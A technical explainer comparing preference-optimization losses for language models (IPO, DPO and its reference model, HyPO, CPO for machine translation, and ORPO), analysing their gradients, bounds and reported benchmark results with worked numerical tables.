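Opposing labels cannot balance each other when all the labels agree, an objection Azar, Guo and colleagues (2023) raised in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced identity preference optimization (IPO). If everybody prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in rewards. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that the policy then overfits whatever the strength of the KL term, because no finite penalty can outweigh an infinite reward difference. The optimum gives $y_l$ zero probability, even if the reference model generated it half the time.

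Most preference datasets have a single label per pair, so the observed agreement is always 100%, even where a second labeller might have disagreed. RLHF trains on the same labels but first fits a separate reward model. In practice, that model gives finite rewards, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

IPO's remedy is to change what the policy maximizes. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents both methods as cases of one objective:

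$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\left[\Psi\bigl(p^*(y \succ y')\bigr)\right] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p^*(y \succ y')$ is the probability that labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the competing responses. RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$, which never exceeds 1. On a labelled pair, this leads to a squared loss with a finite target:

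$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The table shows how far each loss would move a pair's margin from the reference model's, in nats, with $\beta = \tau = 0.1$.

| Share of labellers preferring $y_w$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Unlike DPO, IPO pushes a margin back down if it overshoots its target. But IPO's optimum depends on which responses the dataset compares, while DPO's does not under the Bradley–Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies IPO's dependence in detail.

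The objection is mathematically correct, but its practical importance is less clear. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight on a pair is about 1% once the margin has moved by 46 nats, so an ordinary training run ends long before the margin becomes infinite. The classifier's labels in the film-review experiment were also deterministic, and DPO still did well there. Winata and colleagues recount that the IPO paper demonstrated overfitting on a synthetic bandit problem, which has a handful of options instead of generated text. IPO also shares DPO's main limitation, because it constrains only the margin. In the three-response example with unlabelled C, it could not distinguish the three policies any better than DPO can.

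### The unweighted variant that degenerated

Rafailov and colleagues report that language models can degenerate without the weight in DPO's gradient. Their evidence comes from a baseline called unlikelihood training, which minimizes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When they gave the trained model Reddit posts to summarize, it produced a few words followed by "when" repeated over and over. They kept the baseline for the film reviews but left it out of the summarization and dialogue comparisons because its responses there were mostly meaningless.

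*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) cites this result as evidence that DPO needs its reference model. But the baseline lacks the entire sigmoid weight, not only $m_{\text{ref}}$. For any $\alpha$ above zero, its loss has no lower bound, because it keeps falling as the dispreferred response becomes less probable, and the weight on reducing that response's log-probability never shrinks. A logistic loss has a weight that shrinks as the margin grows, even without a reference model.

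The first step of DPO has the same direction as a step of the baseline with $\alpha = 1$, because the policy and the reference model start out the same and every pair therefore has a weight of 0.5. The two methods diverge only as DPO reduces the weight on pairs where the policy has come to favor the chosen response more strongly than the reference model does. The baseline's degeneration is therefore good evidence that a ranking loss needs some damping, but it leaves open whether the damping has to come from a reference model.

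### Varying β and removing the reference model

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that does isolate the reference model. They first varied $\beta$ in ordinary DPO, starting from two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They trained on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4. They measured quality on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 prompts with GPT-4's own answers, and the results are corrected for its bias towards long answers. The table also shows how often the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability on held-out pairs.

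| β | Mistral score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly | Tulu score | Tulu pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The best values are 5 to 10 times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models, and quality falls sharply just below them. A score near 16 has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so small differences in the table mean little, but Tulu's collapse is clear.

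The weight formula explains this sensitivity. A pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.25 once the margin has grown by $(\ln 3)/\beta$ nats, which is 11 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, 110 at 0.01 and 220 at 0.005. A smaller $\beta$ also shrinks the whole gradient, but the adaptive optimizers standard for language models largely undo this by rescaling gradients.

Even a well-chosen $\beta$ controls only the probabilities of whole sequences. Liu and colleagues compared individual token probabilities before and after DPO and found very large changes concentrated in a small set of tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-text token lost the most probability, and it lost more at smaller values of $\beta$, so outputs became longer. SLiC-HF's summaries also grew longer under a cross-entropy term that controlled only whole sequences.

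For the decisive comparison, they trained Mistral-7B with the DPO loss but no reference model. They also tried an unusual reference, a frozen copy of the model that scores each response without the prompt. The table gives the best result for each, after tuning $\beta$.

| Training | Score | Pairs ranked correctly | Average output length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | |
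| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| Frozen model without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |
| No reference model | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |

The policy trained without a reference model improved on its starting point and did not collapse, even with no other anchor. But it scored lower than DPO, and its answers were twice as long.

Its best $\beta$ is 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues show that this loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, and suggest that the extra entropy helps to prevent degeneration. A simpler explanation is that a large $\beta$ stops the loss from pushing a pair further apart almost as soon as the ranking is correct. At $\beta = 100$, a pair with a margin of just 0.05 nats has a weight below 1%, and the loss is nearly the same as RRHF's hinge without a margin, applied to summed log-probabilities. Without the damping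 that a reference model provides, the policy seems to have done best when each pair stopped affecting training as early as possible.

The extra length probably comes from the same sums of token log-probabilities. If a preferred response has 300 tokens and a dispreferred one has 200, and both average −1 nat per token, the starting margin is −100 solely because of the difference in length. At $\beta = 0.1$, a loss without a reference model gives this pair a weight of almost 1. If the shorter response were preferred, the weight would be almost 0. Training would then be driven mainly by pairs in which the longer response is preferred. DPO subtracts the reference model's margin, which equals the starting margin, so both pairs start with a weight of 0.5.

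The result from using the frozen model without the prompt supports this explanation. Without the prompt, the model cannot measure whether a response answers the question, but its log-probabilities still reflect the response's length and how ordinary its wording is. Using them reduced the average output from 745 to 389. The reference model thus removes the policy's starting margin from the loss, which then depends only on how training has changed that margin.

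### Other models as the reference

Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models in place of the usual frozen reference model and tuned $\beta$ for each. This replacement should make little sense if the reference model is there to keep the policy near its starting point.

| Reference model | Score of the Mistral-7B policy | Score of the Tulu-2-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own starting model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
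| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each policy improved with one of the stronger models as its reference. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference model helps if it is similar enough to the policy. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu is a fine-tuned Llama 2. With a less similar reference model, Tulu scored below its starting point and degenerated whenever $\beta$ was 0.1 or less. Two policies are too few to establish the rule, but the results show that the choice of reference model matters.

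With a suitable stronger reference model, the best $\beta$ rose to 1. At that value, a preference pair gets nearly full weight when the policy's margin is several nats below the reference model's, and very little weight when it is several nats above. Training therefore pulls the policy towards the stronger model's margins, which is more like learning from a teacher than staying close to the starting model. The Mistral policy scored 20.25, almost the same as its reference model's 20.55.

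Liu and colleagues find it notable that Llama 3 could help Tulu as a reference model, since the two models split text into different tokens. This difference makes it impossible to directly compute a KL penalty between their next-token distributions. But DPO needs only a total log-probability for each response, which any language model can provide.

The reference model does not have to stay frozen. TR-DPO, a variant of DPO, updates it during training to follow the policy. In a 2026 comparison on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, TR-DPO beat ordinary DPO in all four settings, for example by 31.8 to 24.3 on AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama base model. When the reference model becomes a copy of the current policy, $m_{\text{ref}}$ equals $m_\theta$ again and every weight returns to 0.5. An update thus removes the reduction in weight on pairs that have already moved, and TR-DPO's better results suggest that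 this reduction was too strong in these runs.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind RRHF, make that comparison in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They argue that DPO's damping is misplaced on "pessimistic" pairs, where the reference model gives the dispreferred response the higher probability. In their example, $\beta = 1$, $m_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $m_\theta = -1$. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but because it has improved by 2 nats, the pair's weight has fallen to 0.12, compared with 0.73 without a reference model. They call this premature satisfaction. About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were pessimistic even for a version of Llama-3-8B already trained with SimPO, so a better reference model would not remove the problem.

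Their fix, HyPO, replaces $m_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly get the ordinary DPO loss, and the others get the loss without the reference term. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2. The setup in the second row differs from DPO only in the clipping.

| Training | Length-controlled score | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
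|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9% |
| HyPO, clipping only | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4% |
| SimPO | 30.7 | 26.2 | |
| HyPO, full version | 34.7 | 33.6 | |

Clipping produced a clear gain, larger than the gain from adding a cross-entropy term to DPO. The main reported result, an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO, comes from the full version, which also uses a SimPO-trained reference model and requires an extra margin of 10 nats. Averaged over the base and instruction-tuned Llama models, clipping accounts for about half of the full version's advantage over DPO. Clipping alone does not clearly beat SimPO, which uses no reference model. The full version scored lower than DPO on a test of grade-school math problems in three of four settings, by up to 5 points, but its average over six general tests, including this one, was higher than DPO's in three of the four.

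Premature satisfaction may not be the main reason that clipping works. The controlled comparison used $\beta = 0.01$, at which the example pair would have nearly the same weight under DPO (0.495) as without a reference model (0.502). Clipping matters only for pairs with reference margins of around −100 nats, and in many of those the preferred response is probably much longer. The raw win rate rose by 6.6 points and the length-controlled score by 4.5, as one would expect if HyPO also made the answers longer.

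One can also argue for leaving these pairs alone. Yuan and colleagues treat a negative margin as an error because the policy generates text without the reference model, but it generates one token at a time and never selects between two finished responses by their total probability. A detailed answer can be phrased in far more ways than a short one, so each phrasing may be very improbable even under a model that nearly always answers in detail. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the policies that ranked about 70% of pairs correctly were the ones with runaway length, lower scores or outright degeneration. Even the ideal optimum $\pi^*$ ranks a pair wrongly if the reward difference is too small to overcome the reference model's margin.

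A pessimistic reference model is sometimes right because the label is wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the mistake in that case. For such a pair with a reference margin of −100 and $\beta = 0.01$, the weight under DPO falls to 0.25 after the margin has moved 110 nats in the wrong direction. Under HyPO, the margin has to move 210 nats to reach the same weight.

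## CPO: a uniform reference and a likelihood term

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) drops the reference model on every pair, whereas HyPO drops it only on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. CPO also adds cross-entropy on the preferred response. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues developed the method for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), to improve models that gained little from further supervised fine-tuning.

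### Memory and speed

Xu and colleagues object that DPO uses twice the memory, because it keeps both the policy and the frozen reference model loaded, and takes twice the processing time, because it runs the two models one after the other.

Both figures are too high for most training runs. Training a model requires memory for gradients and optimizer state as well as weights. With Adam, the usual optimizer, this commonly comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, and a frozen reference model adds 2. The reference model also needs only a forward pass, while the policy needs a backward pass too, which takes about twice as much computation. The reference model therefore adds roughly a third to the total computation.

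The memory complaint is even weaker for CPO's own experiments. Xu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter with 12 million weights and left the original 13 billion weights unchanged, so the policy and the reference model differ only in the adapter. A trainer could keep one copy of the shared weights and switch between two adapters. The second adapter would take about 24 megabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for a second full model.

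As in any DPO run on a fixed dataset, developers can also store the reference margins in advance and drop the frozen model. The DPO trainer in EasyDeL, a training library, supports this. Storing the margins saves computation only from the second pass through the data, because the frozen model has to process each pair once either way, so a single-pass run like CPO's saves none. Stored values don't help if the policy keeps generating new responses or if the reference model changes during training, as in TR-DPO. For an ordinary fixed dataset, though, efficiency is a weak reason to give up the reference model.

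### How a uniform reference cancels

CPO's derivation starts from the DPO loss and replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $U$, a distribution that gives every response the same probability $u$. The reference margin is then $\log u - \log u = 0$, which leaves the plain logistic ranking loss on the policy's own margin $m_\theta$:

$$L_{\text{prefer}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m_\theta)$$

$U$ has to be uniform over whole responses (up to some maximum length, since no distribution can give infinitely many texts equal probability). If it instead picked each token uniformly, its log-probabilities would not cancel. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token would lower a response's log-probability by 10.4 nats, so a preferred response five tokens longer than the rejected one would have a reference margin of −52 nats.

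As Liu and colleagues showed, $L_{\text{prefer}}$ corresponds to using an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, so nothing in it preserves what the policy learned in fine-tuning. It also keeps the starting margins that DPO subtracts, which likely caused the bias towards long answers in their run without a reference model. CPO was originally used for translation, where two versions of one sentence tend to have similar lengths, so this bias has much smaller length differences to act on.

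### What Theorem 1 proves

Xu and colleagues defend the uniform reference with a theorem. The reference model in it is not the usual fine-tuned checkpoint. It is $\pi_w$, an ideal policy that matches the distribution of the preferred responses exactly, and the proof takes this to mean $\pi_w(y_w \mid x) = 1$ for every pair. Write

$$a = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^\beta, \qquad b = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^\beta, \qquad c = \pi_w(y_l \mid x)^\beta$$

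With $\pi_w$ as the reference model, the DPO loss on a pair is

$$-\log \frac{ac}{ac + b} = -\log a - \log c + \log(ac + b)$$

Since $c$ does not depend on $\theta$, adding the constant $C = \log c$ leaves the gradient unchanged and removes the middle term. And because $c$ is at most 1, replacing it with 1 in the last term can only raise the total:

$$-\log a + \log(ac + b) \;\le\; -\log a + \log(a + b) = L_{\text{prefer}}$$

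So $L_{\text{prefer}}$ is an upper bound on this DPO loss, shifted by a constant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the approximation works because training lowers this upper bound.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions conflict. If $\pi_w$ gives the preferred response probability 1, it gives every other response probability 0, so $c = 0$ and $C$ is minus infinity. As $c$ approaches zero, the shifted loss still approaches $-\beta m_\theta$, which is linear in the policy's margin. This limiting loss has no minimum, and its weight on a pair never shrinks, which is also true of the unlikelihood baseline that degenerated in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Under the theorem's literal assumptions, a well-behaved loss is therefore a substitute for a worse one.

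The bound is also much more general than the theorem suggests. For any reference margin whatever,

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})}\bigr) \;\le\; \log\bigl(1 + e^{-\beta m_\theta}\bigr) + \beta \max(0,\ m_{\text{ref}})$$

and the last term is a constant. $L_{\text{prefer}}$ therefore bounds the DPO loss for the ordinary fine-tuned checkpoint too, and even for a reference model that ranks every pair the wrong way round. A bound that holds for all reference models can't show that CPO approximates DPO with any particular one.

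It is also loose. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$, and its third column assumes a nearly ideal $\pi_w$ that gives the dispreferred response a probability of $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion.

| Policy's margin (nats) | $L_{\text{prefer}}$ | DPO loss plus C, nearly ideal reference | DPO loss plus C, limit for the exact ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.13 | −1.31 | −2 |
| 40 | 0.02 | −1.87 | −4 |

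As the margin grows from 20 to 40 nats, the upper bound falls by only 0.11, while the nearly ideal DPO loss falls by 0.57. A policy trained on $L_{\text{prefer}}$ therefore gets a much smaller average gradient with respect to the margin in this range than it would from the nearly ideal DPO loss.

The theorem shows only that lowering $L_{\text{prefer}}$ also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, which is unsurprising because both fall as the margin grows. It doesn't show that the two losses produce similar policies, or that either keeps the policy close to any particular policy, so the case for CPO's ranking loss has to rest on experiments.

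### From a constraint to a likelihood term

Like any ranking loss, $L_{\text{prefer}}$ allows both responses to become improbable together. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues add a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{prefer}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\bigr] < \epsilon$$

This is a forward KL, from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a penalty with a multiplier $\lambda$, and they set $\lambda$ to 1. Since $\pi_w$ puts all its probability on $y_w$, only one response contributes to the KL divergence, and its contribution is $1 \cdot (\log 1 - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x))$. The full loss is then

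$$L_{\text{CPO}} = L_{\text{prefer}} - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The second term is ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred response. (This step needs $\pi_w$ to give the dispreferred response zero probability, which is exactly what makes the constant in Theorem 1 infinite.)

The policy can't realistically satisfy the constraint. Xu and colleagues call $\epsilon$ small, but a KL divergence below 0.1 would require the policy to put more than 90% of its probability on one exact translation. A 30-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 gives a divergence of 6.7. A real constraint would also stop affecting training once the policy satisfied it, but a term with fixed weight keeps training the policy to make the translation more probable, however probable it already is.

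Like the best-response targets in RRHF and SLiC-HF, the term reinforces the ranking loss and does not hold the policy near its starting point.

### The weight of each term

CPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with strengths

$$\underbrace{1 + \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}_{\text{preferred, up}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}_{\text{dispreferred, down}}$$

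At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Xu and colleagues used, and a margin of zero, these are 1.05 and 0.05. The downward push stays below 0.1 even on a badly misranked pair. Going by the formula, CPO is close to plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with a small penalty on the rejected ones.

This depends on the likelihood term being a sum over tokens. If the code averages over tokens instead, the term's effective weight falls from 1 to $1/|y_w|$, making it much weaker relative to the preference term.

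| Likelihood term | Push on preferred response | Push on dispreferred response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over tokens | 1.05 | 0.05 | 21 |
| Averaged, 10 tokens | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Averaged, 30 tokens | 0.083 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Averaged, 300 tokens | 0.053 | 0.05 | 1.07 |

CPO joined the TRL library in March 2024, according to the code repository for *ALMA*, the translation model that CPO was built to improve. Hugging Face's documentation, *CPO Trainer*, gives the likelihood term a default weight of 1.0 and lists a default $\beta$ of 0.1. It describes the logged likelihood loss only as a mean, without saying whether the mean is over responses or tokens. Tokens are more likely, because the cross-entropy function in Hugging Face's language models averages over tokens by default, according to the forum post *Alternative Language Modeling Loss Calculation*, and a trainer that relies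 on this default would do the same.

If so, the default setting gives a sizeable anchor on a sentence-length translation but almost none on a long chat answer, where the likelihood term would supply about 6% of the push on the preferred response. Hugging Face presents CPO as suitable for chat, so anyone using it for chat should check this in the code and probably raise the likelihood term's weight. The documentation also describes $\beta$ as controlling deviation from the reference model, which seems to be left over from DPO. CPO has no such model, and $\beta$ only scales the margin.

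### The best of three translations

The training data come from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with human translations. Xu and colleagues paired English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, in both directions, with 2,009 sentences per language pair. Each source sentence had three translations: the human one, one by GPT-4, and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they were about to train. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two models with about 10 billion parameters each, scored all three without using a reference translation. Xu and colleagues took the translation with the highest average score as the preferred response and the one with the lowest as the dispreferred response, and discarded the third. This gave about 20,000 pairs. They also added about 2,000 human comparisons, which made little difference to the results.

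CPO does not use the human translation as a fixed target because it can be worse than a model's. For example, the human translation of one Chinese sentence refers to Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council only as "CEP", while GPT-4 and ALMA both wrote out the name. KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's version above the human one for 73% of translations into English, and XCOMET did so for 60%. For translations out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%.

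Cross-entropy on the human text would train the policy to reproduce such omissions. CPO uses a human translation as the likelihood target only if it is the best of the three, and if it is the worst, the ranking loss lowers its likelihood. The likelihood target is therefore always the text that the ranking loss favors. BRIO's two terms can conflict, as they did over the stray "click here".

The drawback of this agreement is that the anchor inherits the metric's errors. If XCOMET overrates a phrasing, translations that contain it win more often, and both terms then reinforce it. A human-written target would at least provide some evidence independent of the metric. Fixing the candidates before training limits the damage, as it did in RRHF.

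The two translations in each pair are also unusually similar. Both are usually good, and Xu and colleagues chose them that way so that the policy would learn to reject translations that are "good but not perfect". According to Razin and colleagues' account of likelihood displacement, pairs like these carry the highest risk. A ranking loss without an anchor would therefore probably work poorly here, and a likelihood term would probably help more than it would on ordinary chat data.

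### Comparison with fine-tuning and DPO

All the runs in the table start from ALMA-13B-LoRA and use the same preference data. The scores are averages over five languages on test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition.

| Training | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B-LoRA) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
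| Likelihood term only | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

Xu and colleagues use an estimate that a difference of 1.24 on either metric agrees with human judges about 80% of the time. CPO's gain over the starting model exceeds 1.24 on both metrics for translation from English and on XCOMET for translation into English. The pattern is much the same in runs with a 7-billion-parameter ALMA.

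Fine-tuning on the best of three translations (second row) accounts for about 70% of CPO's XCOMET gain when translating into English. When translating from English, it slightly lowers both scores, even though it uses the same targets as CPO. Better targets are therefore not enough, and the comparison with the dispreferred translation adds a good deal. It is hard to see how a downward push of 0.05 against an upward push of 1.05 could have that much effect, which is another reason to suspect that the code averages the likelihood term. This isn't conclusive, because a small push in a consistent direction can add up over a run.

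DPO made the model slightly worse, and adding the likelihood term turned this into a clear improvement. This is the most informative comparison in the table about anchors, because DPO has a reference model in both runs. On these data, then, the reference model did not substitute for the likelihood term. With the likelihood term in place, replacing the reference model with a uniform one did not reduce quality. For translation into English, CPO and DPO with the likelihood term are tied. For translation from English, CPO leads by 1.00 on KIWI-XXL and 0.52 on XCOMET. Human judges would agree with gaps of this size between 60% and 75% of the time.

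The DPO baseline may be weaker than necessary. Xu and colleagues kept the default $\beta$ of 0.1 and report no search for a better value, though the best values on chat data were several times smaller. They also report no log-probabilities, so displacement is still a plausible explanation for DPO's failure, but nobody has checked it on these models.

In their ablation of the two terms, Xu and colleagues also trained with the ranking loss alone. They plot the results in a chart but print no scores, and report only that removing either term lowers performance. The missing scores matter a great deal because this run has neither a likelihood term nor a reference model. Even a good result would have been weak evidence that the ranking loss is safe alone, because one pass through the data at a batch size of 128 took only about 170 steps, which gave an unanchored policy little time to drift.

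In another experiment, Xu and colleagues kept both terms but changed the dispreferred translations. Instead of real translations with low scores, they used copies of the preferred translation with words randomly deleted and swapped. KIWI-XXL scores fell from 85.74 to 83.13 for translation from English and from 82.43 to 82.18 for translation into English. A policy that already translates well rarely writes scrambled sentences, so it has little to learn from avoiding them. If the squeezing account is right, penalizing such improbable text also does some harm.

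### Better translations, or better scores?

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so the gains could partly reflect the metrics' biases. When they chose the pairs with XCOMET alone, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English still rose to 85.43, almost as high as with both metrics. However, the two metrics may share some biases because they belong to the same family. BLEURT, a metric from outside that family, rose by about one point for translation from English and 0.8 for translation into English.

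They also argue that the metrics must be hard to exploit because fine-tuning and DPO on the same data failed to raise the scores for translation from English. This argument is weak, since one method's failure to raise a score is little evidence of how another method raised it.

Human ratings are better evidence. Four bilingual speakers graded English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 for ALMA to 5.16 for the CPO-trained model. The CPO-trained model's translation was better in 37.5% of the comparisons, worse in 22.2%, and tied in the rest.

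Nobody rated translations from English, where KIWI-XXL had improved most. For these translations, CPO lowered overlap with the human translations (BLEU) from 31.87 to 27.03, while fine-tuning and DPO each lowered it by only about one point. Xu and colleagues dismiss BLEU as outdated for strong models, with some support from COMET-22, a learned metric that also uses the human translation and rose from 87.00 to 87.74. The CPO-trained model may simply word correct translations differently from the human translators. But BLEU would also fall if the policy had drifted towards phrasing that its graders overrate. The likelihood term could not have prevented that drift, because the same graders had picked the target texts.

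## ORPO: supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one loss

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) starts from a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned, whereas CPO starts from one that already translates well. Both losses include cross-entropy on the preferred response, but in ORPO this term has to teach the model to answer prompts, while a ranking term corrects unwanted behavior the model learns in the process.

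### What fine-tuning alone gets wrong

The method grew out of a small pilot experiment. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a pretrained model with 350 million parameters, on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and tracked the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair. The log-probabilities rose together, as in the experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, and dispreferred responses sometimes became more probable than preferred ones.

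Hong and colleagues explain this by noting that cross-entropy doesn't directly penalize tokens other than the target. Raising the target token's probability does lower the probabilities of the alternatives at the same position, but only at positions along the preferred response. Once the dispreferred response has diverged from it, the loss has no direct effect on the remaining dispreferred tokens, and whatever the model learns about dialogue in general makes them more probable too. For a pretrained model, this increase is partly a sign of success, since the dispreferred responses are also attempts to answer the prompt.

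### The odds of a response

ORPO uses length-normalized probabilities. For a response $y$, let

$$P = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

so that $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the preferred and dispreferred response, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\log P_w}_{L_{\text{SFT}}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{OR}}, \qquad L_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

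Because $P$ is a per-token figure, odds of $k$ don't mean that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not to, which is how Hong and colleagues interpret them. Their interpretation would be correct if $P$ were the response's actual probability. A 100-token response with $P = 0.5$ has odds of 1 but an actual probability of about $10^{-30}$. The normalization is essential because actual sequence probabilities are so small that $1 - \pi_\theta$ is practically 1. Without it, the odds ratio would be practically equal to the probability ratio.

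Unlike the ranking losses in the earlier sections, $L_{\text{OR}}$ depends on the probabilities themselves as well as the margin between them. When $P_w$ is twice $P_l$, the term is 0.15 at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 but 0.40 at 0.02 and 0.01, so it slightly favours keeping a correctly ranked pair probable. Cross-entropy rises from 0.22 to 3.91 over the same range, so $L_{\text{SFT}}$ still provides nearly all the protection against the preferred response becoming improbable. The effect reverses on a wrongly ranked pair. Swapping the two probabilities gives 1.95 at the high values and 1.11 at the low ones, so the model can reduce $L_{\text{OR}}$ by making both responses less probable.

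### The gradient

The derivative of $\log \text{odds}$ with respect to $\log P$ is $1/(1 - P)$. Applying the chain rule to $L_{\text{OR}}$ gives the direction of the update:

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{OR}} = \delta \left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1 - P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1 - P_l}\right], \qquad \delta = \left(1 + \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)^{-1}$$

(The ORPO paper omits the minus sign on the left-hand side.) The factor $\delta$ serves the same purpose as the sigmoid weight in DPO, shrinking from 1 towards 0 as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

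The bracketed term raises the likelihood of one response and lowers that of the other, each with its own weight. The weight $1/(1 - P)$ increases with the likelihood, from 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ to 10 at $P = 0.9$. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that the denominators amplify the gradient when the likelihood is low. The table shows the combined effect of both factors on the average log-probability of each response, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

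| $P_w$ | $P_l$ | δ | Push up on preferred | Push down on dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 2.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Cross-entropy adds a constant upward push of 1 on the preferred response. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for their best models, a pair with both responses at 0.5 gets a push of 1.1 up on the preferred response and 0.1 down on the rejected one, so the loss amounts to fine-tuning with a small correction. With $\lambda = 1$, the misranked pair in the first row gets 2.07 up and 2.14 down, so the push down on the rejected response is slightly stronger than the combined push up on the preferred one.

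### Odds ratio or probability ratio

The ranking term could have used the ratio $P_w / P_l$ instead of the odds ratio. To compare them, suppose training continues until the sigmoid reaches 0.9, which requires a value of 9 whichever ratio is used.

| $P_w$ | $P_l$ needed with the probability ratio | $P_l$ needed with the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

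The odds ratio reaches the same loss as the probability ratio with a much less extreme contrast between the two responses, provided that the preferred response is fairly probable. Hong and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing it. A model that has not yet adapted to the task still needs many of the tokens in the dispreferred responses, and suppressing them too strongly could cause degeneration. The contrast is milder at the end of training, but the gradients at the start are not necessarily smaller. At $P_w = P_l = 0.5$, the odds ratio gives a gradient twice as large as the probability ratio does.

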